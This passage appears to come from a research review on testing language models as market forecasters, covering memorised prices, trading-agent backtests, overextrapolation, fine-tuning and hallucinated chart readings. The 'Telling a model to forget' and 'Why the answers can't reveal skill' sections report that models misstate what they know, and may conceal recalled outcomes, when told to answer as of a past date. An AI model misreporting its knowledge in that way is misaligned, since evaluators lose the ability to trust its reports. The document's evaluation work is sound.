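One set of results doesn't fit the pattern. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous month-end prices for companies of all sizes, the hit rate was 74% to 76% before the cutoff and 72% to 76% after it. Those rates are far above the 52% to 53% achieved by the specialised network that Jiang, Kelly and Xiu trained, so a quirk in the scoring seems more likely than real skill. Either way, these hit rates are not evidence of recall.

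Newer models also recall price moves. Wang, whose trading-agent study appears in the previous section, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after the model's cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

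### Telling a model to forget

Researchers often try to solve the problem by telling the model, for example, to "use only information available before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 31 December 2015 and asked it for S&P 500 levels between 2009 and 2023. It got the direction right on 97.3% of days before that date and 98.1% of days after it.

The wording and position of the instruction did matter in another test, which asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. When the researchers put a 2010 cutoff only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, GPT-4o answered correctly for 98% of later quarters. When they also put the cutoff in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and was right about 69% of the rest. It may have followed the cutoff more closely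 in the second case, but the result would be the same if it had recalled the answers and withheld them.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) provides evidence that telling a model to answer as of a past date can change what it reports about its knowledge without changing its answers. With this instruction, the share of facts GPT-5 reported knowing fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A tester who relied on those reports would have mistaken recalled outcomes for predictions.

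### Why the answers can't reveal skill

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that better instructions alone would not solve the problem. For example, a researcher might want to know what GPT-4o would have forecast on 1 March 2022 if its training had ended that day. That version of the model doesn't exist, so the researcher has to infer its forecast from the answers of a model trained on data up to October 2023.

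A model that forecasts a past price correctly may have skill, or it may have recalled the outcome. If it forecasts wrongly, it may lack skill, or it may be imitating what people believed at the time. Any answer it gives is therefore compatible with any forecast it might have made had it not seen the outcome. Statisticians call such an ability "not identified", and testing on more old prices doesn't help. Further training meant to make the model forget doesn't solve the problem either, because an outsider who sees only its answers can't tell whether it has forgotten the outcomes or is concealing them.

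A model that recalls nothing when asked may still have relevant memories, because the question may have used the wrong cue. GPT-4o got the direction of Apple's month-end price right 73% of the time when given only the date, but 84% of the time when also given the two previous prices.

Many studies report their main results on prices from before the model's training cutoff, then check them on a small sample from after it. Suppose a model scores 60% on thousands of old forecasts and 52% on 100 new ones. The standard error on the new forecasts is five percentage points, so the eight-point drop is only 1.6 standard errors. The researcher might report "no significant decline" even if almost all of the model's apparent skill was recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend making the post-cutoff results the main analysis if there are enough of them to be informative.

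The proof covers only what can be inferred from a model's answers alone, and reasonable assumptions allow us to infer more. If recalling the outcomes mostly raises scores, a poor result on old prices is more believable than a good one. A model that can forecast well from charts is unlikely to do worse because its training data also included the outcomes, unless an instruction to forget them lowered its performance.

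### Trading agents on new dates and more stocks

Developers have built trading agents by adding software around a language model. FinMem, for example, gives the model a layered memory of past events, and TradingAgents divides the work among several copies of a model, with roles such as analyst and trader. Papers on many such systems reported impressive backtest results.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents with GPT-4o on the stocks of the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies. They compared the middle six months of 2021, before the model's training cutoff, with the last six months of 2024, after it. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem) lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

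Recall would produce this result, but luck could also explain a large fall in any one agent's Sharpe ratio, because a ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1/√0.5, or 1.4. All five agents' ratios fell, but the agents shared a model and a list of stocks, so the five falls are not independent evidence. The same difficulty applies to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), which also measures the bias by how much a model's return relative to the market falls from an earlier period to a later one.

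Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing important events or replacing prices with a random walk. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to memorised outcomes, although the predictions of an agent that tends to answer "buy" regardless of its inputs would change just as little.

Published returns also shrink for reasons other than recall. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reran FinMem on four of the stocks its developers had used, over the same six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows total returns.

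| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |
| Average | 7.6% | 31.6% | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The whole period came before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so a loss of memorized prices can't explain the lower returns. Differences in the model, the settings and the assumed trading costs may all have contributed. A result that depends this much on such details is weak evidence about whether the method works.

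The same researchers tested FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, over 2004 to 2024. When they picked stocks at random from lists that included companies later removed from the stock exchange, buying and holding the stocks returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. When they instead selected stocks with strong past returns, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but its average Sharpe ratio was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buying and holding.

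In Wang's study, none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that might reflect skill. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent did.

All the models in that study had training cutoffs after 2022, so they could have learned about the 2020 crash and rebound. Yet on average the agents cut their holdings from 69% of their money at the market's February peak to 14% at its March low, and had returned to only 42% by the end of June. An agent that recalled the rebound and acted on it would have bought near the low. A model can evidently hold information about the future without using it in a trading decision, so the size of the bias depends on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research that found only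 a modest bias when models forecast next-day returns from news.

### Luck, selection and missing costs

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts, and each produces 100 forecasts that are no better than coin tosses. Each prompt is expected to get 50 right, with a standard deviation of five. The best of 20 independent prompts is expected to get about 59 right, and there is a 44% chance that at least one gets 60 or more. If the researcher reports only the best prompt, readers see a hit rate of about 59% that looks unlikely to be luck. That prompt is expected to get 50 right on its next 100 forecasts.

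Similar prompts produce similar forecasts, so testing 20 real prompts would create somewhat fewer chances of a lucky result than testing 20 unrelated ones. But researchers also choose among models, stocks, dates and trading rules, and they rarely report everything they tried. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of data and report its score on another.

The choice of stocks alone can create a profit in a test. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large today, but an investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would still be large years later. An equal investment in each of the 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%.

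A single reported result can also mislead. *QuantHarness* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models read price indicators and charts, then forecast the next three candles. It reports "up to 80% directional accuracy", based on 8 correct forecasts in 10 overlapping windows from one stretch of S&P 500 prices. About one in 18 people guessing by coin toss would get at least 8 out of 10 right. Six of the correct forecasts were "buy" signals, so always answering "buy" would have scored at least 60%.

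Xiong and colleagues' larger test used 100 price segments for each of eight markets. On four-hour candles, the system's hit rate ranged from 50.7% for Bitcoin to 63.7% for the S&P 500. For crude oil, it scored 55.0%, which they describe as a 34.1% improvement over random guessing. But their random guesses scored only 41.0%, when guessing should score roughly 50%. A forecast that simply followed the slope of a straight line through the last 40 closing prices scored 54.3%.

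Some of the data go back to 2015. Xiong and colleagues don't name the language model they tested, so readers can't tell how many of the outcomes came before its training cutoff.

They also leave out trading costs, which matter for this strategy. Each trade closes at a loss of 0.05% or at a profit 1.2 to 1.8 times as large. With a profit target of 0.075%, a trader with no skill would reach the target first 40% of the time if the price is a martingale. A trader who reached it first 45% of the time would gain an average of 0.45 × 0.075% − 0.55 × 0.05%, or about 0.006% per trade. A cost of 0.01% per trade would turn that gain into a loss.

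Mistakes about timing can also inflate a backtest's results. Wang tested a rule that traded on company headlines and found an average profit of 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices from before the news. When Wang used the actual publication times and the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. A price-only backtest makes the same kind of mistake if it uses the day's closing price to decide on a trade but assumes the trade happened earlier that day.

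Some reported figures may not be measurements. *AI Trading* (Ntale, 2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo identified 80.5% of candlestick patterns, predicted price direction with 58.3% accuracy and earned a 31.2% return in a year, but its tables are labelled "Simulated / Illustrative Data". Ntale explains that the results come from controlled conditions rather than live trading. However, "illustrative" usually describes made-up examples, so these figures are not reliable evidence of skill.

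Even if the results are real measurements, GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the test period's prices in training, because the test covers 2023 and the paper lists the model's training cutoff as April 2024. Ntale says there is no look-ahead bias because each prompt contained only data available at the time, but this overlooks what the model had already learned. The paper also says that Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to beat the market's Sharpe ratio of 0.88, although its table gives Gemini 0.97.

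### Can a backtest be made fair?

The easiest fix is anonymisation, which hides names, dates and price levels. This makes recall harder, but models can be good at inferring what was hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and the correct quarter and year in 93% of Apple's. Overall, it identified 66% of calls from large companies and 31% of calls from small ones.

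Companies were harder to identify from shorter texts. For the largest firms, GPT-4o named the right company from a single anonymised headline 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. A price series should be harder to identify than an earnings call because it has no distinctive phrases, but some episodes are hard to disguise even with the dates removed. In early 2020, the S&P 500 fund in Wang's test lost a third of its value in 23 trading days.

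Researchers could instead test the model only on questions whose answers it says it doesn't know, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that this fails too. When GPT-5 claimed not to know a fact, it still answered correctly 75% of the time if the fact dated from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% for later facts.

Models trained only on text from before the test period can't have learned the test outcomes during training. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of such models with a separate version for each year. A trading strategy based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for strategies based on two models without this restriction. Dividing 0.95 by each of those figures suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was real. The true share could be higher if ChronoGPT-Instruct is less capable than the other two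 models.

The small date-limited models in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so a poor forecast from such a model may be weak evidence of how well a stronger one could do. Testing date-limited models also can't directly show whether ChatGPT or Claude forecasts well, because ChatGPT and Claude have read text from after those cutoffs.

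The cleanest test uses prices from after the model's training, but that requires knowing when its knowledge ends. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates this from a model's behaviour. According to Ren and colleagues, it found that the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their developers stated. An error in that direction only leads testers to discard some usable data. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. It recommends starting the test after the model's release date and checking that later updates to the system prompt don't give the model newer information.

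Live testing is slow. Telling a 52% hit rate from chance takes 2,500 independent forecasts, which is about ten years at one per trading day, and few chatbots stay in service that long. As Wang points out, each trading day also happens only once, so next year's model can't be tested live on the same days.

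## How does a model turn past returns into a forecast?

Researchers need far less data to show how a model uses past returns than to show that it beats chance. They give the model many price histories, record its forecasts and estimate how strongly each past return affected them. The main finding so far is that models forecast higher returns for assets that have recently done well. Economists call this overextrapolation if the models give recent returns more weight than the data justify, and surveys have often found it in human investors.

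### Ranking ten unnamed stocks

Chen and colleagues based their ranking test on 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people competed in 2016 and 2017 to rank ten stocks by their returns over the coming week. GPT-4o saw only the 12 weeks of unnamed returns. The researchers then ran a regression, which finds the weights on past returns that best reproduce the rankings:

rank = a + b₁ × (last week's return) + b₂ × (return two weeks ago) + … + b₁₂ × (return 12 weeks ago) + error

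The rank runs from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Returns are fractions, so a coefficient of 38.84 means an extra percentage point of return moved a stock up about 0.39 places. The last column of the table comes from a similar regression for the stocks' actual returns in the following week. A coefficient of −3.06 in that column means an extra percentage point was followed by a return about 0.03 points lower.

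| Past return | Human ranking | GPT-4o ranking | Actual next return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 12.62 | 38.84 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Two weeks ago | 2.31 | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| Three weeks ago | 2.18 | 1.92 | −3.90 |
| Four weeks ago | 2.58 | 0.87 (not significant) | −2.80 (weak evidence) |
| Five weeks ago | 2.25 | 1.15 (weak evidence) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Six weeks ago | 2.32 | 2.08 | 3.07 |
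| Seven weeks ago | 1.53 | −0.38 (not significant) | 5.32 |

GPT-4o weighted last week's return about 13 times as heavily as the return from the week before, and three times as heavily as people did. When Chen and colleagues replaced each return with the stock's rank that week, past ranks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. Its forecast was nearly the same as last week's ranking.

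GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the human rankings. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings but only 4% in the human rankings, partly because people also had news and other information. People gave last week's losses nearly twice as much weight as last week's gains, while GPT-4o gave gains slightly more weight.

GPT-4o's rankings depended mostly on last week's return, which had no detectable relation to the next week's return in this sample. This is overextrapolation, because the data justified almost no weight on last week's return. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's approach as counterproductive because stocks tend to reverse, but the reversal in this sample followed returns from two to four weeks earlier.

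Stocks that GPT-4o ranked higher tended to have lower later returns, but the evidence is weak. In the simplest test, each place higher in the ranking went with a daily return 0.0012 percentage points lower (t-statistic = −0.35). When GPT-4o had 24 weeks of returns and the researchers adjusted for company characteristics such as size, the difference was 0.0078 points per place (t = −2.05), or about 0.35 points a week between the top and bottom stocks. It is safer to conclude that the rankings were uninformative than that an investor could profit by reversing them.

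### An example with two stocks

Suppose stock A rose 8% last week, stock B fell 8%, and the other eight stocks in the contest moved less. If all ten had similar returns in earlier weeks, the regression implies that GPT-4o would rank A about six places above B (38.84 × 0.16 = 6.2). The human coefficient implies a gap of two places. Copying last week's order would put A first and B last, nine places apart.

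If 3% of each move reverses in the following week, roughly the rate in the table for returns two weeks old, A's expected return is −0.24% and B's is +0.24%, ignoring any general rise in the market. The best ranking would therefore put B first and A last, the opposite of GPT-4o's.

A user would struggle to notice the mistake. Weekly returns in the contests had a standard deviation of 4.25%, so the difference between two independent stocks' returns has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. With an expected difference of only 0.48 points, A would still beat B about 47% of the time.

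### Charts, labels and new data

Chen and colleagues changed the inputs to test whether the pattern depended on them. The coefficient on last week's return stayed between 36 and 38 when they added market data and company accounts. When they presented the same numbers as quarterly changes in companies' cash flow, the coefficient was 39.5. GPT-4o therefore seems to treat sequences of numbers this way in general, regardless of what it may have learned about share prices.

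The pattern was much weaker with candlestick charts. When GPT-4o received a 12-week chart for each stock instead of the table, the coefficient on last week's return fell from 38.8 to 6.3. The coefficients on the three weeks before that declined far more gradually, to 5.0, 3.7 and 2.8. Chen and colleagues note that weekly returns are hard to infer from daily candles. A chart also has no column of returns to sort. GPT-4o still favoured recent winners, but past returns explained only 2.4% of the variation in its rankings, so most of the ranking must have come from other features of the images or from chance.

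Memorised prices probably don't explain these results, because a model that recalled next week's winners would have ranked them first instead of copying last week's order. To check, Chen and colleagues created 1,892 new contests from randomly chosen stocks, some from 2023 and some from after GPT-4o's training data ended. The coefficient on last week's return was 23.3 in the earlier contests and 25.6 in the later ones.

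### The whole market and simulated returns

In the S&P 500 test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the previous 12 monthly returns and asked for a six-month forecast, repeating this for 438 months between 1987 and 2024. The coefficient on the latest month's return was 9.17, so an extra percentage point of return raised the answer by 0.09 on a scale from −1 (down) to 1 (up). All 12 coefficients were positive. Together, the 12 returns explained 69% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers and 19% of the variation in a survey of individual investors, who also gave recent months the most weight. None of the 12 returns had a statistically significant relation to what the market did next.

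Three other models gave similar answers. The coefficient on the latest month was 8.94 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.64 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.04 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their forecasts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.74. Chen and colleagues ran only the market test on these models, so it is unknown whether they would also have copied last week's ranking of individual stocks.

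Following a trend is sensible if the trend tends to continue, so the researchers simulated returns with a known autocorrelation, ρ, which measures how far one month's return carries over into the next. If a month's return is x points above average, the next month's is expected to be ρx above average, the one after that ρ²x, and so on. The expected effect on the next six months combined is x(ρ + ρ² + … + ρ⁶). The middle column below shows this total for a month that was five points above average.

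| Autocorrelation | Expected total for the next six months | GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.1 points below average | 5.87 |
| 0 | Average | 6.43 |
| 0.9 | 21.1 points above average | 6.58 |

GPT-4o responded to the latest month almost the same way each time, although the right response ranges from mildly pessimistic to very optimistic. Twelve months are too few to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.3 from zero. But a series with an autocorrelation of −0.9 zigzags around its average, and one with 0.9 drifts smoothly, so GPT-4o had enough information to treat those two series differently.

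### Can a better prompt correct it?

GPT-4o can name extrapolation as a common investor bias and summarise the research on short-term reversals. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of getting it to apply this knowledge to the S&P 500. The most elaborate used a 2014 study by Greenwood and Shleifer, which found that investors expect recent returns to continue and are usually wrong. The researchers had a model rewrite the prompt based on that study, adding a description of the bias and an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern would reverse.

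The sum of the 12 coefficients measures the effect of raising every month's return by the same amount. Since past returns did not detectably predict the market, the ideal value in both columns is close to zero.

| Addition to the prompt | Coefficient on the latest month | Sum of all 12 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 40.2 |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 37.2 |
| Choose an appropriate model for the data | 7.61 | 37.6 |
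| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 32.7 |
| Description of extrapolation, based on Greenwood and Shleifer | 6.21 | 30.7 |

The last prompt reduced the coefficient on the latest month by about 30% and the sum by 24%. It is also the hardest for an ordinary user to think of, because the user has to know which way the model errs. The general warning about bias slightly increased the weight on the latest month. Clifton Green, one of the researchers, concluded in a January 2026 talk that an effective correction would require changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning (summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*).

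### Changing the model's parameters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired answers. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

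The parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W turns a list of numbers x representing a token into Wx. LoRA changes this to Wx + BAx, where A and B are two much thinner matrices. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and training adjusts only A and B. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while two thin matrices with a width of 16 together contain 160,000. Gao and colleagues put the cost of the whole training at a few hundred dollars.

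The first experiment used artificial series for which the best possible forecast is known. The model saw 40 past values and forecast the next two, then received a new value and revised its forecasts. Before fine-tuning, it overreacted to new values. In series of pure noise, when it raised a forecast by 10 points, the outcome was on average about 4.6 points below the new forecast. Fine-tuning the model on about 30,000 examples, with the best possible forecasts as answers, reduced this shortfall to 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

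However, the correction worked much better one step ahead than two steps ahead. When the data are pure noise around zero, the best forecast is always zero. The fine-tuned model's forecasts of the next value averaged 0.2, but its forecasts of the value after that averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 12.

For real stocks, Gao and colleagues trained the model on monthly returns of S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2011, using each stock's actual next return as the answer. They tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024, without giving it names or dates. They also tried two prompts on the original model, one telling it to be a "sophisticated rational investor" and one explaining extrapolation and warning against it. The middle column of the table shows how much the forecast changes for each extra percentage point of return last month. The last column shows the difference in actual returns for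 each one-point difference in forecasts, which should be 1 if the forecasts are the right size.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Weight on last month's return | Actual difference per point of forecast difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.394 | −0.074 |
| Told to be a rational investor | 0.430 | −0.068 |
| Warned about extrapolation | 0.234 | −0.098 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.120 | 0.136 |

The warning cut the weight on last month's return by 41%, more than any prompt did with GPT-4o, but the forecasts were still in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning made the weight negative, so the model predicted reversals, and its forecasts were in the right direction on average.

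Fine-tuning seems to have overcorrected the bias, although Gao and colleagues conclude that it corrects it. In the actual returns, the weight on last month was −0.048, so the fine-tuned model predicted reversals about two and a half times as strong as those that occurred. A one-point difference between its forecasts for two stocks corresponded to a difference of only 0.14 points in their actual returns. The forecasts explained about 0.1% of the variation in returns, too little for a user to notice.

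The model's forecasts also became too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, which would compound to about 41% a year. At least three-quarters of the forecasts were for gains of roughly 1% or more. Fine-tuning may have made the model slightly better at ranking stocks against each other, but it would predict a gain for nearly any share a user asked about.

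### Do newer models still extrapolate?

GPT-4o is an old model. Chen and colleagues first released their results in September 2024, and the newest model in their later comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of the stock contests or the S&P 500 test on a model released in 2026, so the exact coefficients shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

The closest recent evidence is *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which tested fourteen leading models in simulated markets. In the basic version, 20 copies of one model traded one stock over 20 rounds. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. A fixed payment for each share at the end kept the stock's underlying value at 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, regardless of its past prices.

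The models also forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead and earned a bonus for accuracy. Their forecasts followed recent price changes and gave the most weight to the latest. Price bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged this and other biases, and larger when prompts encouraged them.

This shows that extrapolation is not unique to GPT-4o, but extrapolating may not always have been a mistake here. If most traders buy after a price rise, the price is likely to rise again, and a trader who expects this is forecasting correctly. An individual user's question to a chatbot doesn't affect the S&P 500 in this way.

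There is also evidence that more capable models extrapolate less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed models a graph of 40 past values from an artificial series and asked them to forecast the next ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the values were more persistent than they were. Forecasts from the larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to matching the true persistence. Telling a model to act as a rational investor helped modestly across the study's wider set of questions, but it did nothing for Qwen3-32B.

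Capability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than these larger models, which date from 2023 and 2024, but it put more weight on the latest month of the S&P 500 than GPT-4o did. The tasks may explain the difference. Bini and colleagues described their series as a "stable random process" and supplied 40 values, while Chen and colleagues supplied 12 and asked the model how it felt about the stock market. Running both tasks on the same models would show whether the wording matters more than the model.

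The 2026 models that Guo and colleagues tested predicted gains too often, but the study did not estimate how much weight they gave to past returns. The models may have extrapolated too much from a rising market or had a general tendency to answer "up".

### Does the resemblance to people reveal the cause?

Chen and colleagues attribute the forecasts to statistical patterns in the training data, some of which reflect human biases, and caution that their results do not show that language models think as people do. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn to extrapolate by training on financial journalism and investment forums, and that human feedback in later training may reinforce this tendency. This is plausible, but neither study tested it by changing the original training data. Fine-tuning can change a model's forecasts, but its success does not explain how the model came to make the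 original ones.

People and models both overreact most when a series has little persistence. This is one of the closest resemblances between them, but it has a simpler explanation than shared psychology, because any forecaster that applies one fixed rule to every series will show the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster always expects half of the latest deviation from average to carry over into the next period. It overestimates persistence by 0.5 when the true value is zero, by 0.3 when it is 0.2, and not at all when it is 0.5.

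The models' explanations don't establish how they turn past returns into forecasts either. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to justify its S&P 500 forecasts, it mostly cited recent positive returns and upward momentum. That fits the regression results, but market commentary often uses such phrases, and a model can produce them without having used that reasoning to make its forecast.

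## Do models report patterns that are not in the data?

When GPT-4o justified a forecast by citing recent positive returns, a user could at least check the claim against the table. Some claims fail that check because the model reports a price, chart formation, trend or reason that the data do not contain or support. Researchers usually call these invented patterns hallucinations.

A model can state a price that never occurred, misread what a chart shows, or give a reason that doesn't support its forecast or had no effect on it. Including accurate prices in the prompt helps prevent false prices but does little to prevent false reasons, because a model can read every candle correctly and still explain the candles wrongly.

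### False prices

Early chatbots often made up prices. Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, asked language models to give historical stock prices and explain financial terms, and found "serious hallucination behaviors". One of the four remedies they tested had the model write a query for the price instead of recalling it, which is roughly what a chatbot with a search tool does today.

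Their study is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem remains when a model has to rely on memory. GPT-4o, for example, gave S&P 500 levels for dates after its training data ended.

Models can give nonsensical forecasts even when they are given past prices. *NSW-EPNews* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on electricity prices from New South Wales. The models received one day of half-hourly prices, usually with temperatures and news summaries, and were asked for the next day's 48 prices. The paper reports frequent hallucinations, including fabricated and malformed price sequences.

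Their definition of a hallucination is broad, though. Their software flagged a reply if more than 10 predicted prices matched any price from the day before, if at least 20 differed from the previous day's prices by the same fixed amount, or if one value appeared more than five times. It also flagged replies that it could not read as a list of numbers. Most of these checks detect copying, which is sometimes good forecasting. A model that answered "no change" for a share price 48 times in a row would be flagged, even though repeating the last price beat every other method Tan and colleagues tried on stocks.

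### Misread charts

Charts give a model more opportunities for error, because it has to find the right candle, match it to a date and judge its height against an axis. *Losing the Plot* (2025), a study of how vision-language models handle damaged charts, describes models making up values, mistaking a rise for a fall, confusing one line with another, and adding reasoning steps that nothing in the chart supports. Noise and hidden areas make these errors worse. In one example, the chart is so corrupted that people struggle to read it, but the model still attempts an answer.

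The best recent measurement for candlestick charts comes from Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding*. They wrote 1,200 questions with checkable answers, none of which requires predicting a future price. A typical question is whether high volume accompanied a moving-average crossover, the point where a short-term average crosses a longer-term one. To answer, a model has to locate the crossover, find its date, and compare that day's volume bar with earlier ones.

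The best model that answered directly from the image got about 40% of the questions right. Many questions combine several observations, and an answer had to be fully correct to count, so this score doesn't mean that the model misread 60% of candles. But interpreting a chart for a user also requires combining observations, and a single wrong date can make the whole interpretation wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained Fin-Thinker, a small model, to write and run code that measures the chart. Of its answers, 53.2% were correct, but only 43.1% were both correct and fully supported by the chart or the measurements. Nearly a fifth of its correct answers therefore lacked full support. GPT-5.6 judged the support and had also guided the creation of Fin-Thinker's training examples, so it may have overrated the support in answers that resembled those examples.

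### A reason that contradicts the forecast

*FinZero* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample answer about Bollinger Bands that contains both a false reading and a false reason. Bollinger Bands are a pair of lines above and below a moving average, usually at a distance of two standard deviations of the last 20 prices.

The five closing prices in the invented table at the start have an average of 102.62 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Five-day bands would therefore be at 100.12 and 105.12, and Friday's close of 104.60 would be near the upper one. The broker Fidelity says that John Bollinger, who created the indicator, considers a price relatively high near the upper band and relatively low near the lower band. Traders call a price that has risen too far "overbought" and expect it to fall back. One common rule, which *TSRBench* (2026) uses in a test of reasoning about data series,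 is to sell above the upper band and buy below the lower one.

The sample answer describes an hourly Bitcoin chart in which "Bollinger Bands are slightly above the price, indicating a possible overbought condition". It then predicts a rise, with a confidence score of 75.

If both bands are above the price, the price has fallen below the lower band, which is the opposite of overbought. If only the upper band is above the price, this means very little, because the upper band is usually above the price. An overbought condition would be a reason to predict a fall.

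These mistakes can cancel out. A trader who correctly saw that the price was below both bands and followed the usual rule would also have predicted a rise. A test that scored only the direction could therefore count the answer as correct.

The answer appears among the outputs in a diagram of how the researchers fine-tuned FinZero from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model far smaller than leading chatbots. It may come from any stage of that process. It is an example of the error but doesn't show how common the error is.

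A larger model could make a subtler version of the same mistake. In a *TSRBench* example, a model had to choose which of five trading rules had kept losses smallest on a price series. It described the series as relatively steady and chose MACD, an indicator that follows trends. Bollinger Bands had done best, which suggests that the price was swinging around its average. The model's explanation sounded reasonable, and only a backtest of the five rules showed that it was wrong.

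### Why accuracy on real charts can't reveal the reason

Suppose a share has climbed for weeks and then closes above its recent range on heavy volume. Chart readers call this a breakout and treat the volume as confirmation. If a chatbot cites the breakout and correctly predicts a rise, it may have responded to the breakout, or it may predict a rise for any chart that slopes upwards and mention whatever formation it can find near the end.

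Testing on more real charts doesn't easily show whether a model detects breakouts or only follows the slope, because upward breakouts tend to come at the end of a rise. Both kinds of model will give the same answer on nearly every chart, so their hit rates will be nearly the same.

Wang makes this argument precise in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*. Suppose the trend and the breakout disagree on a fraction ε of charts, and a tester examines m charts. The chance that any of them separates the two models is at most mε. So a tester who tries to tell which kind of model gave the answers will be wrong at least ½(1 − mε) of the time for one of the two kinds. If the trend and the breakout disagree on one chart in 1,000 and the tester uses 100 charts, this error rate is at least 45%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The limit applies to every score the tester could calculate from the charts, outcomes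 and answers, including scores for calibration or the quality of explanations.

The proof is weaker if the disagreements are common. If the trend and the breakout disagreed on one chart in ten, about ten of 100 charts would be useful, and the formula would no longer rule out a successful test. The tester would still have to find those charts and examine the model's answers to them separately, since overall accuracy would combine them with the other 90.

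A more reliable method is to edit the chart. The tester removes the breakout, leaves the earlier trend unchanged, and asks the model again. A model that uses breakouts should then lower its probability of a rise, while one that follows only the trend should not. If a model that uses breakouts changes its forecast in the right direction in a share ½ + δ of n independent pairs of original and edited charts, the chance of mistaking it for one that follows only the trend is at most exp(−nδ²/2). With 351 pairs, which Wang used for most models, and a model that changes its forecast correctly 70% of the time, that chance is below 0.1%.

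### Four sets of charts

Wang took real price histories of stocks, funds and cryptocurrencies, mostly 60 candles long, and replaced what happened next with artificial outcomes. Because Wang controlled how these outcomes were generated, the right response was known with a certainty that real markets don't offer.

| Set of charts | What Wang controlled | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No-signal market | Outcomes have no relation to the chart | Say 50% or abstain |
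| Edited pairs | Two charts differ only in one candlestick pattern | Move the probability the way the pattern's rule implies |
| Reversed trend labels | Rising charts lead to rises in one version and to falls in another | Avoid relying on the trend |
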